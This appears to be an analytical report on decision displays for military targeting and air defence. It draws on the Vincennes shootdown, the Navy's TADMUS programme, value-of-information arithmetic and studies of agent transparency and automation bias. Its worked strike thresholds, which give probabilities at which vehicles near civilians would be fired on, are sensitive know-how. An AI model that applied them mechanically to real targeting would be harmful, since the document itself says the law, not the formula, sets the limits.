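*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) applied this reasoning to screens at NASA's Mission Control, where engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's engines and sometimes had to decide quickly whether to stop a burn. The computer already had the sensor readings, so the problem was which of them to show. The method calculates the best action given every reading, and then the best action for an expert who sees only a core set. Showing another reading is useful only if it would change the expert's action, and the software weighs that improvement against the harm done by the delay while the expert reads. A second version predicts what a less experienced user would do with each reading, since that user may not know how to interpret it.

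An earlier system from the same project went into service in 1993, and a prototype of its successor used the method to highlight critical readings in colour. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about the system but give no measurement of whether decisions improved.

Designers of a targeting display can follow the same rule and leave a fact off the first screen if it could not change the choice, alone or combined with other facts the officer could still get in time. On the main road, this rule excludes the launcher's exact model and a sharper version of the same picture. It keeps the base rate, because a flag that is right about a quarter of the time when the base rate is 2% is nearly good enough to act on when it is 30%. It also keeps facts that determine the consequences of each choice. If the commander learned that the lorries on the track had no passengers,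 so that a wrong strike would be only three times as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold would fall from 90% to 75%. She could then strike on the flag alone, despite learning nothing new about the flagged vehicle. The officer should still be able to call up the other facts, since the next decision may depend on them.

Officers may also draw conclusions from what a display leaves out. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) presents a mathematical model of software that reveals only some features of a case. In the model, the best selection depends on how the user interprets it. A selection designed for people who ask why they are seeing a fact may confuse people who take the fact at face value. If a display gives an image's age only when the image is old, an officer who knows this will take a blank to mean "recent", while a newcomer may take it to mean "unknown".

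### What happens with real people

All these calculations assume an ideal reasoner, who loses nothing but time from extra information because she can always ignore it. Real users can misinterpret a machine's advice or give it the wrong weight, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, so the calculated value is the most they could gain.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of a fact as the rise in an ideal decision-maker's expected payoff when she learns it. They can also calculate how much a fact adds to what a person's decisions already reflect. In one analysis, they used existing data from people who had judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the attainable value, the judgements of people working alone about 15%, and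 the judgements people made with the AI's help only about 30%. People who had the AI's help therefore left much of the information in its predictions unused.

Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Two AI models were equally accurate, but one used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people could make little sense of them. That model could add more to people's own judgment, and it reduced their errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other, a very small difference in the expected direction. When the display also highlighted the features through which that model added new information, the reduction was 6.9 points. However, the researchers had designed the task so that the AI would have information people lacked, and wrong estimates harmed nobody.

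*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) proves that software that can show help in only a limited share of cases should show it where it is expected to improve the person's decision most, and never where the expected benefit is negative. The help tested was an AI's answer rather than a further fact. In recorded decisions about fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without the AI's answer and 76% with it. A policy that showed the answer in at most about 30% of cases reached 81%. Showing it whenever a case looked uncertain never did better than always withholding it, since help isn't necessarily useful in a hard case.

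Giacchetta and colleagues then tested the policy with 545 people. Those who classified blurred images were right 80% of the time when the software chose when to help and 77% when they chose for themselves. With emails there was no reliable difference. People who asked for advice about an email followed it 96% of the time, compared with 85% for those who received it unasked. An officer might also discount a fact that appears without her asking, even if the software chose it well.

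Advice can also change what a person looks for next. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theoretical paper, models someone who receives AI advice and can then spend time or effort gathering more information before acting. The advice can make her final decision worse if it leads her to gather less. Stopping early may still be rational for her, because it saves that time or effort. In targeting, much of the harm from a wrong strike falls on people on the road, so an officer's own sense of when she has looked enough is a poor guide.

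### Objections to the arithmetic

The formula needs only the ratio between the harm of a wrong strike and the harm of a missed launcher. Many people would refuse to weigh a dead child against a missed launcher, but every decision made at a known probability implies a limit on that ratio. A commander who holds fire when the target is 89% likely to be a launcher treats a wrong strike as at least about eight times as bad as a missed launcher. One who strikes at 27% treats it as less than half as bad. Officers who can't state a ratio may still be able to say that the second position is unacceptable.

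Some sources of information can be compared without the ratio. Guo and colleagues extend their method to disputed or unknown payoffs by checking whether one source is better across a wide range of payoffs. A drone crew that confirms 95% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles is at least as useful as the crew in the example, whatever the commander's values. She therefore knows which crew to send, but she still has to decide whether to fire. Her stated values may also depend on how the question is worded. Hamm (2015), in *Benefit or Harm Framing Influences People's Reported Threshold Probabilities*, found that the probability of strep throat at which people would give antibiotics depended on whether the question stressed benefit or harm.

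A second difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities in a war, but a rough figure is often enough. As Hamm notes, precision matters only near the threshold, and in the launcher example a commander holds fire whether the base rate is 2% or 4%. A staff can also estimate how often flags are right by counting, without knowing the software's error rates. If patrols checked 60 flags on a road last month and found 16 launchers, about 27% of flags there were right. The enemy can make such a count out of date. If decoys raised the share of other vehicles that the software flags from 5% to 15%, a flag on the forest track would be right only 72% of the time.

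Overconfidence is harder to deal with because the calculation uses the same probability that a new fact might show to be wrong. A commander who is 99.5% sure of a target would still be 96% sure after the drone crew failed to confirm it, so by her own figures the look is worthless. If targets of this kind are genuine only 95% of the time, the look is worth about 0.31M. The people involved in the Minab strike were reportedly highly confident in the database listing, and with that confidence as its input, the formula could have valued a new satellite picture at zero. The remedy is to start from how often listings of that age prove wrong. Horvitz and Barry saw a similar weakness in their own system and wanted software that could assess its confidence in its conclusions.

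The legal objection is the strongest. If a missed launcher were four times as bad as a wrong strike, the action threshold would be 20%, and the formula would recommend striking vehicles with up to an 80% chance of being civilian. An attacker could not defend such a strike, because the law requires attackers to verify the target and presume civilian status in case of doubt. The formula is therefore safe to use only on targets that the law already allows a commander to strike, where it can give a reason to hold fire.

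The law doesn't express those limits as a percentage. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe that Additional Protocol I does not specify how much doubt rules out an attack, and that states have long attacked some targets despite some doubt. They reject a single threshold of certainty and argue for assessing the whole situation instead. They use formulae to show how the considerations depend on one another, but warn against treating a targeting decision as a mechanical calculation. Schmitt later welcomed a change to the Pentagon's law-of-war manual in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. He found it sensible that, under the revised manual, some doubt does not always rule out an attack.

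The duty to verify also limits when a commander may skip a check to avoid delay. On the road where half the vehicles are launchers, the arithmetic shows that an even chance of the vehicle leaving is enough to justify striking without the drone. But if the drone is already overhead and can look in a few seconds, the check is feasible and the commander may be legally bound to make it.

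## How do experienced officers judge under pressure, and which displays help them?

In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about decisions they had made at real fires. Most said they had seen what kind of fire it was and had known from that what to do, without comparing options. Klein had expected them to describe weighing options against each other, as decision theory recommends.

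Klein named this process recognition-primed decision-making. An experienced person matches the situation to a familiar type, which brings to mind which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next, and an action that usually works. She then imagines carrying out that action in the present case, and does it if it seems likely to work. If she foresees a problem, she adjusts the action or considers the next one that occurs to her. Because she takes the first option that seems good enough, she may miss a better one.

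In analytical decision methods, a person lists every option, weights each criterion, rates the options and adds up the scores. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, think such methods may suit a novice with an unfamiliar problem, but not an expert who has to act immediately. An air-defence officer with full information would use about twelve variables to judge one contact, and may have several contacts to judge.

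Expectations help experts notice when they have matched a situation to the wrong pattern. Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire that didn't die down. The living room was hotter than a fire of that size should have made it, and the fire was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in a basement that he hadn't known about. A display that makes failed expectations easy to see can prompt a commander to reconsider in the same way.

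Klein's interviews relied on memory, and people may forget an option they rejected in half a second. A chess experiment he and colleagues published in 1995 gives firmer support, because the first moves that came to skilled players' minds were much better than chance. But in 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only when the surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with clear feedback. Fire commanders get feedback by seeing how each fire ends, but few air-defence officers have faced a real attack, so most of the patterns they recognise come from exercises.

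### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. During the battle, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the events from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The ship's radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes later, three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of a possible threat. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the consoles. The missiles killed all 290 people on the aircraft.

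The crew's wrong match began with a radio code. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a ship's query, and the Airbus answered only with a civilian code. But the sailor who supervised identification had aimed his query device near the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so a military aircraft on the ground probably replied. The sailor announced a possible F-14 fighter, and an operator attached that label to the contact on a large screen. The tactical information coordinator, who passed reports to the senior officers, queried the aircraft again and got only a civilian code, but he remained convinced it was an F-14.

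Recent events made the label plausible. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend, and the aircraft did not respond to warnings. In the previous month, US ships in the region had challenged aircraft 150 times, with 125 of the challenges going to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But those figures were a poor base rate because they covered only aircraft that a crew had already found suspicious. Airlines had scheduled ten flights from Bandar Abbas that day. One officer jumped up and said the contact might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

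Then the crew began to report that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the ship's computer | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nautical miles | 10,000 feet, climbing | The aircraft had begun to descend |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet |
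| 8 nautical miles, at impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

These recollections come from several people, and later events distorted some of them. The inquiry traced one figure of 7,800 feet to the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. But the coordinator testified that he had reported a descent before the launch, and the inquiry put his first report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, suggested that the coordinator might have misread his console, or read out distances that others took for altitudes. The distances would have been falling as the aircraft approached. Medical officers who advised the inquiry offered a psychological explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the data to fit the attack he expects.

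The correct altitude was available throughout, in digits on a small panel at the coordinator's console. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence also had a panel in front of him, but he passed on the report without checking the panel. Rogers usually left these panels to his operators and watched the large screens, which could not show altitude in real time.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that knowing the aircraft was climbing would have settled the question, because a climbing aircraft at that distance could still have attacked. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the report might have been decisive. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. All three still considered Rogers's decision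 reasonable given what his crew had told him.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft, and its captain judged it no threat after noting an altitude of 11,000 feet. His decision was easier because his ship was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

The inquiry does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. Aegis recorded the aircraft's height and code accurately, but Crowe pointed out that it was never supposed to identify types of aircraft. The crew therefore had no correct machine recommendation to reject, and nobody put together the accurate readings spread across their consoles in time.

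Crowe repeated the false report of a descent when he first spoke publicly. He said the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. After the inquiry, he recommended that the Navy find a way to separate crucial information from the rest and consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays.

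### A display built around how officers think

The shooting led the US Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers also had the opposite error in mind. In 1987 the captain of the USS Stark had held his fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached, and its missiles killed 37 of his crew. (The project's papers are careless with these events. One dates the Vincennes shooting to 1986, and another gives 27 deaths on the Stark.)

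*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) is the programme's main account of its display. It draws on an earlier analysis of how a ship's captain and tactical action officer, his deputy for fighting the ship, work. When these officers assessed a situation, 87% of their exchanges of information involved feature matching, in which they compared events with ones they had met before. Another 12% involved story building, in which they worked out a new explanation for evidence that fitted no familiar pattern. They chose 94% of their actions by recognising a tactic that suited the rules of engagement. These percentages do not measure how much depended on each exchange or action, and the 12% may have included the hardest cases.

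The researchers then watched experienced teams work through simulated missions with the Navy's existing displays. Officers forgot contacts' numbers or confused them, recalling 7003 as 7033. They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending and attributed one contact's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a contact regardless of later information. The Vincennes records contain a possible example of confused numbers. The airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131 early in its flight. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 and for five seconds had the details of a different aircraft, 110 miles away. The inquiry did not treat this as a cause.

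Altitude shows why memory mattered. Hutchins and colleagues explain that crews generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat, one below 10,000 feet as more suspicious, and one in between as ambiguous. Flight 655 was in between when Rogers decided to fire, so officers could infer little about its purpose from its altitude alone. Its steady climb would have been more informative, but they had to work out the trend from memory.

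The designers left the decision to the officers and showed numbers as pictures where they could. They arranged the display in modules, which *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) describes one by one.

| Module | What the officer sees | What he no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Clearly labelled readings for one contact | Search a panel of digits |
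| Track history | A graph of the contact's height and distance over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Remember its path, or work out who can hit whom |
| Response manager | A bar for each planned action, running from the earliest useful moment to the latest, and a pointer that moves as the contact approaches | Remember which actions are done and which are due |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the current label, and the assumptions behind it | Hold the whole argument in mind |
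| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares that mark which readings fit a known threat | Recall what is typical |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent contacts and the latest alert about each | Check every contact in turn |

A revised version has a small arrow beside each altitude, pointing up, down or level. It takes up almost no space and requires no calculation. If the large screen had shown this arrow, the captain and his advisers could have checked the report of a descent at a glance. They might still have fired, as Crowe argued, but they would have had to explain why an aircraft they believed was attacking was climbing.

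The basis-for-assessment module is for cases that call for story building. It shows the evidence behind the software's label of threat, non-threat or unknown, and an officer can call up the case for another label. It also lists missing information and the assumptions he would have to make to accept the label. To treat a contact as a threat, for instance, he may have to assume that it is carrying a weapon. Morrison and colleagues expected that seeing this assumption would prompt him to look for a way to check it, such as sending a friendly aircraft to inspect the contact.

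For Flight 655, the evidence for a threat would have included its departure from an airfield that fighters used, its course towards the ship and its failure to answer warnings. The evidence against would have included its climb, its position inside an airway and its civilian code. The military code would probably have been missing from the list, because the ship's main computer never linked that code to the airliner. But labelling the aircraft a "non-threat" also required assuming that an airliner had left late and that its pilot was not listening to the warnings. Both assumptions were true, but Rogers had no quick way to confirm them. The list could have shown him that the case for an attack was weaker than it sounded, without proving that the aircraft was harmless.

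### The test with eight teams

Eight expert Navy teams tried the prototype in a simulated control room. Each worked through four scenarios, two with the existing displays alone and two with the prototype added, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many contacts, little time and considerable ambiguity.

At set moments, the researchers asked each captain and his action officer which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but there was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then. The teams were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or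 aim fire-control radar at more contacts with the prototype. Some experts doubted that these were good measures, since a commander who understands the situation may prefer not to provoke anyone. Morrison and colleagues show the size of these effects only in charts.

The teams exchanged less sensor data by voice when they had the prototype, but the difference was barely statistically significant (t = 2.16, against a threshold of about 2.13). There was no overall difference in clarifying messages, although the paper's abstract reports that the teams needed significantly fewer communications to clarify the situation. With the prototype, a smaller share of the clarifying messages were questions about speed, altitude and electronic signals, and a slightly larger share were questions about ambiguous orders. According to the abstract, the display also increased confidence and reduced workload, but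 the paper gives no measurement of either.

Officers liked the prototype. They were looking at it in 66% of the observers' one-minute checks and rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They mostly used the quick modules in its upper half, but they valued the list of evidence when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated the prototype highly as a way to avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, but this is only their opinion. The paper does not report how often teams fired on the wrong aircraft with or without the prototype, which is a serious gap because the programme began with the destruction of an airliner.

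The experiment also can't show which part of the display helped. The researchers lacked the resources to test the modules one at a time, so there are no separate results for the arrow and the list of evidence. They tested an earlier version of the display, which was not linked to the ship's map, and officers asked one another where contacts were just as often with the prototype as without it. After the test, the designers added a map and dropped the coloured squares, which officers had disliked and had not used as intended. The squares were meant to support feature matching, the most common way of thinking in the task analysis, so a module can evidently fit a theory of how officers think and still be of little use to them.

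In 1999 the Navy was preparing a larger trial. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned to compare eight six-person teams using an ordinary simulator with eight that also had the display and special training. The captain and action officer needed only a 45-minute tutorial on the display, while the training took about five and a half hours. If the second group did better, it would be unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from the display, although five further teams had used the display without the training.

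### Shapes and digits

TADMUS replaced many numbers with graphics, assuming that people absorb pictures faster. Laboratory work suggests that whether they do depends on how clear the case is. In 1989 Coury, Boulette and Smith asked people to identify the state of a system from several readings. Some people saw the readings as digits and others as a polygon whose shape changed with the values. When the readings pointed clearly to one state, people answered faster with the polygon. When some readings were uninformative and had to be ignored, people answered more slowly with the polygon than with the digits, because it was hard to pick a single reading out of the shape. Uncertainty had little effect on how quickly people used the digits.

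In *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, Coury and Boulette (1992) added deadlines to the same kind of task. They trained 20 people, measured how long each took without a limit, and then allowed them 100%, 50% or 25% of that time. How people coped with the deadlines depended on the display and the uncertainty of the case. They also describe an earlier study of visual inspection by Coury and Drury, in which accuracy did not fall significantly even under the tightest limit, although measures of heart rate and fatigue showed strain. A demanding display can therefore look better in a short test than it would after four hours on watch.

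Neither task resembled air defence or put lives at stake. Still, the results are a reason to keep digits beside any summary shape. An officer may instantly recognise the pattern produced by an incoming missile, but an unidentified aircraft at 12,000 feet is the kind of case where one reading conflicts with the others, and a single shape can hide the conflict. The altitude arrow avoids this problem because it represents only one variable.

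### Layers, alerts and clutter

People can hold only about four separate items in mind at once, according to a 2001 review of the evidence by the psychologist Nelson Cowan. Experts get round this limit by grouping details into familiar patterns, but an officer watching five contacts with twelve variables each has 60 values to follow, many of which keep changing. The display has to show most of these values so that the officer doesn't have to remember them.

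A common solution is to layer the information. The TADMUS prototype put the modules for quick decisions at the top and those for closer analysis below. In the revised version, small panels along the bottom showed the most urgent contacts and changed places as priorities changed, and the officer could open a fuller record of any contact. Layers keep the first view simple, but a fact on a lower layer helps only someone who thinks to look for it. Aboard the Vincennes, an experienced officer did not look down at a panel directly in front of him. Any fact that could reverse the decision therefore belongs on the first layer, even if it is usually unremarkable.

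An alert can draw an officer's attention to a hidden fact. TADMUS officers found the prototype's text list of alerts harder to use than its graphics, so the designers replaced the list with a button on each contact's panel. The button changes colour when something new has happened since the officer last looked. Pressing it brings up the contact's past alerts. Each is shown with its age, which officers wanted to know and would otherwise have had to work out from clock times.

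People who see too many alerts can learn to dismiss them. In 2006 van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of those overrides were justified, and a doctor who is usually right to dismiss a warning has little reason to read the next one. Commanders could learn to dismiss warnings about old target data in the same way.

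A crowded screen also slows people down. *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St. John et al., 2005) tested software that dimmed the symbols of less threatening aircraft without removing them. In a simulated air-defence task, 27 experienced Navy users responded to threatening aircraft 25% faster with the dimming than without it. They still spot-checked the dimmed aircraft, and the software had very little effect on which ones they judged to be threats. Users with less experience or more work might have skipped those checks. Even so, this is stronger evidence for a single display feature than TADMUS produced.

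Highlighting can do more harm than dimming if it draws attention away from everything else. In a 1999 study of visual search, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull found that marking a target helped people find the targets they expected but made them more likely to miss an important one they did not expect. Maven's yellow boxes mark targets in the same way, so an analyst who goes from box to box may find the launcher quickly but miss the children playing beside it.

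### What fits into twenty seconds

Text is the slowest part of a display to absorb, and reading time is easy to estimate. In a 2019 review of reading research, Marc Brysbaert put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At roughly 240, an officer reads four words a second, or 80 words in 20 seconds. That would allow ten words for each of the eight items a commander needs to know, but only if he does nothing except read. If he spends half the time looking at the picture and deciding, he can read 40 words, or five for each item. Codes, figures and a moving deck would reduce this further.

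At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, one person deciding alone would have time to read about 14 words per decision. If 20 people worked in parallel, each would have time to read about 290 words per decision. Speech is slower than reading, at roughly 150 words a minute, so a 20-second spoken report contains about 50 words. A spoken report leaves the officer's eyes free but occupies a voice channel. On the Vincennes, the internal circuits were so busy that the crew had difficulty passing information.

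Forty words can still hold a good deal. This invented message about Flight 655 has 32:

"Contact 4131 is unidentified. It is climbing steadily through 12,000 feet inside a civilian airway and heading towards us. It is transmitting only a civilian code and has not replied to warnings. A Dubai flight is overdue for departure. We have forty seconds until the last safe shot."

An officer could read the message in about eight seconds, but it was easy to write because its author knew that the aircraft was an airliner. Someone convinced that it was an F-14 could have written an equally short message citing the fighters at Bandar Abbas, the holiday warning, the unanswered challenges and the reported military code, and almost every word would have been true. The shorter the message, the more the officer's judgement depends on whoever chose the facts. A fixed place for evidence against the current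 label, as in the TADMUS list, limits that person's influence and adds perhaps ten words.

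## Does showing the machine's reasons improve judgement?

The TADMUS display gave officers a list of the evidence behind each label, but its designers never tested the list apart from the rest of the screen. Human-factors specialists, who mostly study people supervising robots and drones, have since usually found that people judge a machine's recommendation better when they can see its reasons. But computer scientists who study explanations of machine-learning advice have often found that seeing the reasons makes people agree with the machine more, even when it is wrong.

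### Three levels of transparency

Many of the human-factors experiments use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. In this literature, an agent is software or a robot that pursues a goal with some independence. Agent transparency is how far a display shows what the agent is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. The model applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the agent instead of the surroundings.

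| Level | What the display shows | Text from drone-control experiments | Possible text for the launcher under the trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed action | "A1 sector search on friendly boat" | Fire on this vehicle with Battery B |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Hawk is the fastest UAV" | Two of three images show launch rails. Battery B can fire soonest |
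| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | "It is uncertain how long the search will take" | Shells land in three minutes. The vehicle may have left by then |

Graphics can replace some of this text. Chen and colleagues describe a design in which a larger icon marks a vehicle that would arrive sooner and a fainter icon marks one that lacks the right equipment. An operator can see at a glance why the software passed over the nearest vehicle.

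Such a display is meant to encourage appropriate reliance, and Chen and colleagues expected it to lower people's trust in an unreliable agent. They also point out that an operator may rightly overrule a bad recommendation and then choose something just as bad, an error that a count of acceptances and rejections can hide.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but a designer can leave out a level of transparency. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. If so, a commander with twenty seconds could do without the reasons. Bhaskara (2017) reviewed this research for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* and noted that nobody had tested the suggestion.

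### Choosing between two plans

The most encouraging result comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016). College students directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle on missions such as searching for a boat. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered another as a fallback. Each student completed eight missions with the plans alone, eight with reasons added, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, and eight with both the reasons and a note of what was uncertain, such as fog's effect on speed.

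The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because the software did not account for something outside its data, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. The students had received that information in messages before the mission. Bhaskara reports how often they accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones. The last row below combines the two rates, weighted to reflect that five in eight recommendations were right.

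| | Plans only | Plans and reasons | Plans, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected a wrong recommendation | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Judged correctly overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |

Students who saw only the plans did little better than the 63% they would have got right by accepting every recommendation. The reasons helped students judge both good and bad recommendations, while the note of uncertainty helped mainly with bad ones. Neither response time nor workload rose.

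Two features of the experiment made the students' job easier than an officer's. The supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The students also knew the fact the software had missed, so they only needed to notice the mismatch. An officer who has just heard that a friendly patrol has entered the wood would be in a similar position if the display showed which reports the software had used.

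Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of work based on Chen and colleagues' model, reports that people again performed best with the fullest display and their workload did not rise, but they took significantly longer to respond. The amount of text may explain the delay. Bhaskara reproduces a sample of the reasons, forecast and note of uncertainty from this experiment, about 59 words in total. Reading them at four words a second would take about 15 of a commander's 20 seconds.

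The same review mentions an experiment by Helldin and colleagues that is closer to deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher. People classified targets with the help of automatic software. When they were given information about the accuracy of the sensors and the uncertainty of the readings, they classified more targets correctly, but they also took longer to decide and had a heavier workload.

### When more information did not help

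In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students monitor a simulated robot travelling with an infantry squad. One group saw icons showing the current state of four resources, including the battery and communications. Another group also saw coloured zones that marked hazards and advantages along the route, such as possible shelling or smooth ground. A third group saw all of this, plus the robot's predicted resources at the end and its level of certainty about each zone.

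The researchers asked questions such as which resources had fallen most recently. The three groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76% on the questions used to compare them, and no two groups differed significantly. Workload did not differ either, and the researchers did not report response times. Students who saw the zones were much better at explaining why a resource had fallen (86% and 79%, against 31% for those without zones), but the students without zones had no way to know the answer, so the researchers left that question out of the main comparison.

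The experiment had only 15 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real effect, and Boyce and colleagues suggest treating it as a pilot study. In their comments, 12 of the 15 students who had the fullest display named the icon for the robot's present state as useful. Three named the zones, and nobody named the forecast. The students had no decision to make, so they had little reason to look ahead.

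In a later experiment with the same robot, each person used all the versions of the display. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, people understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when they saw its forecasts, and their workload did not increase. The improvements were modest, and the choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in how well people understood the reasoning. Information about uncertainty, which had helped Mercado's students, gave no further benefit.

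One experiment is evidence against showing officers how old their data is. Wright and colleagues had people guide a military convoy through a simulated town while doing several other tasks. Software called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. Some people saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as dense fog ahead, and some saw the reason and the time of the report behind it, written as "1 [h]". People who saw the reason without the time accepted fewer bad recommendations than people who saw no reason. Adding the time cancelled most of this benefit, and Bhaskara found no significant change in response time or workload that could explain the loss.

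The note about time was hard to interpret. A driver who reads that a fog report is an hour old still has to work out whether the fog has cleared. An officer would have the same trouble with a launcher photograph marked "9 h". A label such as "Photographed nine hours ago; launchers here usually move within two" would spare the officer that step, although this experiment did not test such wording. When Wright and colleagues repeated the study with information about both routes on the screen, the reasons made little difference overall, but people who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when they had the reasons.

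### Professionals, and the reviews

Most of these participants were students. The main exception is the experiment in van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024). Its participants were 34 ship's navigators, who interpreted the display of a system that steers a vessel clear of collisions and groundings without a crew member at the helm. According to Koen van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the designers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators, using Endsley's goal-directed task analysis, and then developed the display in workshops with five.

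The thesis reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload, and it presents the results as support for showing the system's reasoning. Its summary gives no separate result for time. Ship's officers resemble commanders more than students do, because they are trained to judge moving contacts and know what the rules require. But a navigator often has minutes to interpret a crossing ship, and nobody is trying to deceive him.

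According to the reviews, showing the machine's reasons tends to help, but the benefit of showing anything more is less certain. Most of the five studies in Bhaskara's review found better performance when people saw the agent's reasoning, but further layers of information did not reliably improve performance and sometimes made it worse. Bhaskara concluded that transparency did not appear to affect response time or workload, though in one route-planning experiment people who had more information spent longer at each checkpoint.

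van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), working in Norway, reviewed 17 controlled experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They also found a trend in favour of transparency, with results that varied by task and type of agent. The findings were promising for people who respond to an agent's proposals, which is the position of an officer approving a target, and these people did not generally pay for the benefit with a higher workload.

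### Newer experiments from Western Australia

Since these reviews, Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues have run a series of larger experiments with a simpler task. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a typical version. A map shows a search area, two unmanned vehicles and the route each would take, and the participant picks the better vehicle. 73 undergraduates did this for 150 missions, for course credit and a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. The researchers based the sample size on their earlier results, in which fuller transparency had improved decision accuracy by about 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

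In the earlier experiments, showing the software's reasoning saved time, though one might expect it to slow people down. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people who saw more of the reasoning made better and faster decisions and reported a lower workload. (Stating the software's confidence, which the study also tested, did not improve accuracy.) A good display may save time by making a comparison that a person would otherwise make in her head, just as the TADMUS arrow spared officers from working out whether an aircraft was climbing.

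*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) is more troubling for military use. The researchers varied how often the software was right. When it was right 65% of the time, seeing its reasons in full helped people stop rejecting good advice. When it was right 90% of the time, people tended to accept its bad advice even when they saw the fuller reasons. They still made faster decisions and reported less workload with the fuller display. Armed forces will want software that is right at least 90% of the time, so they should expect users to accept bad advice even when the software shows its reasons in full.

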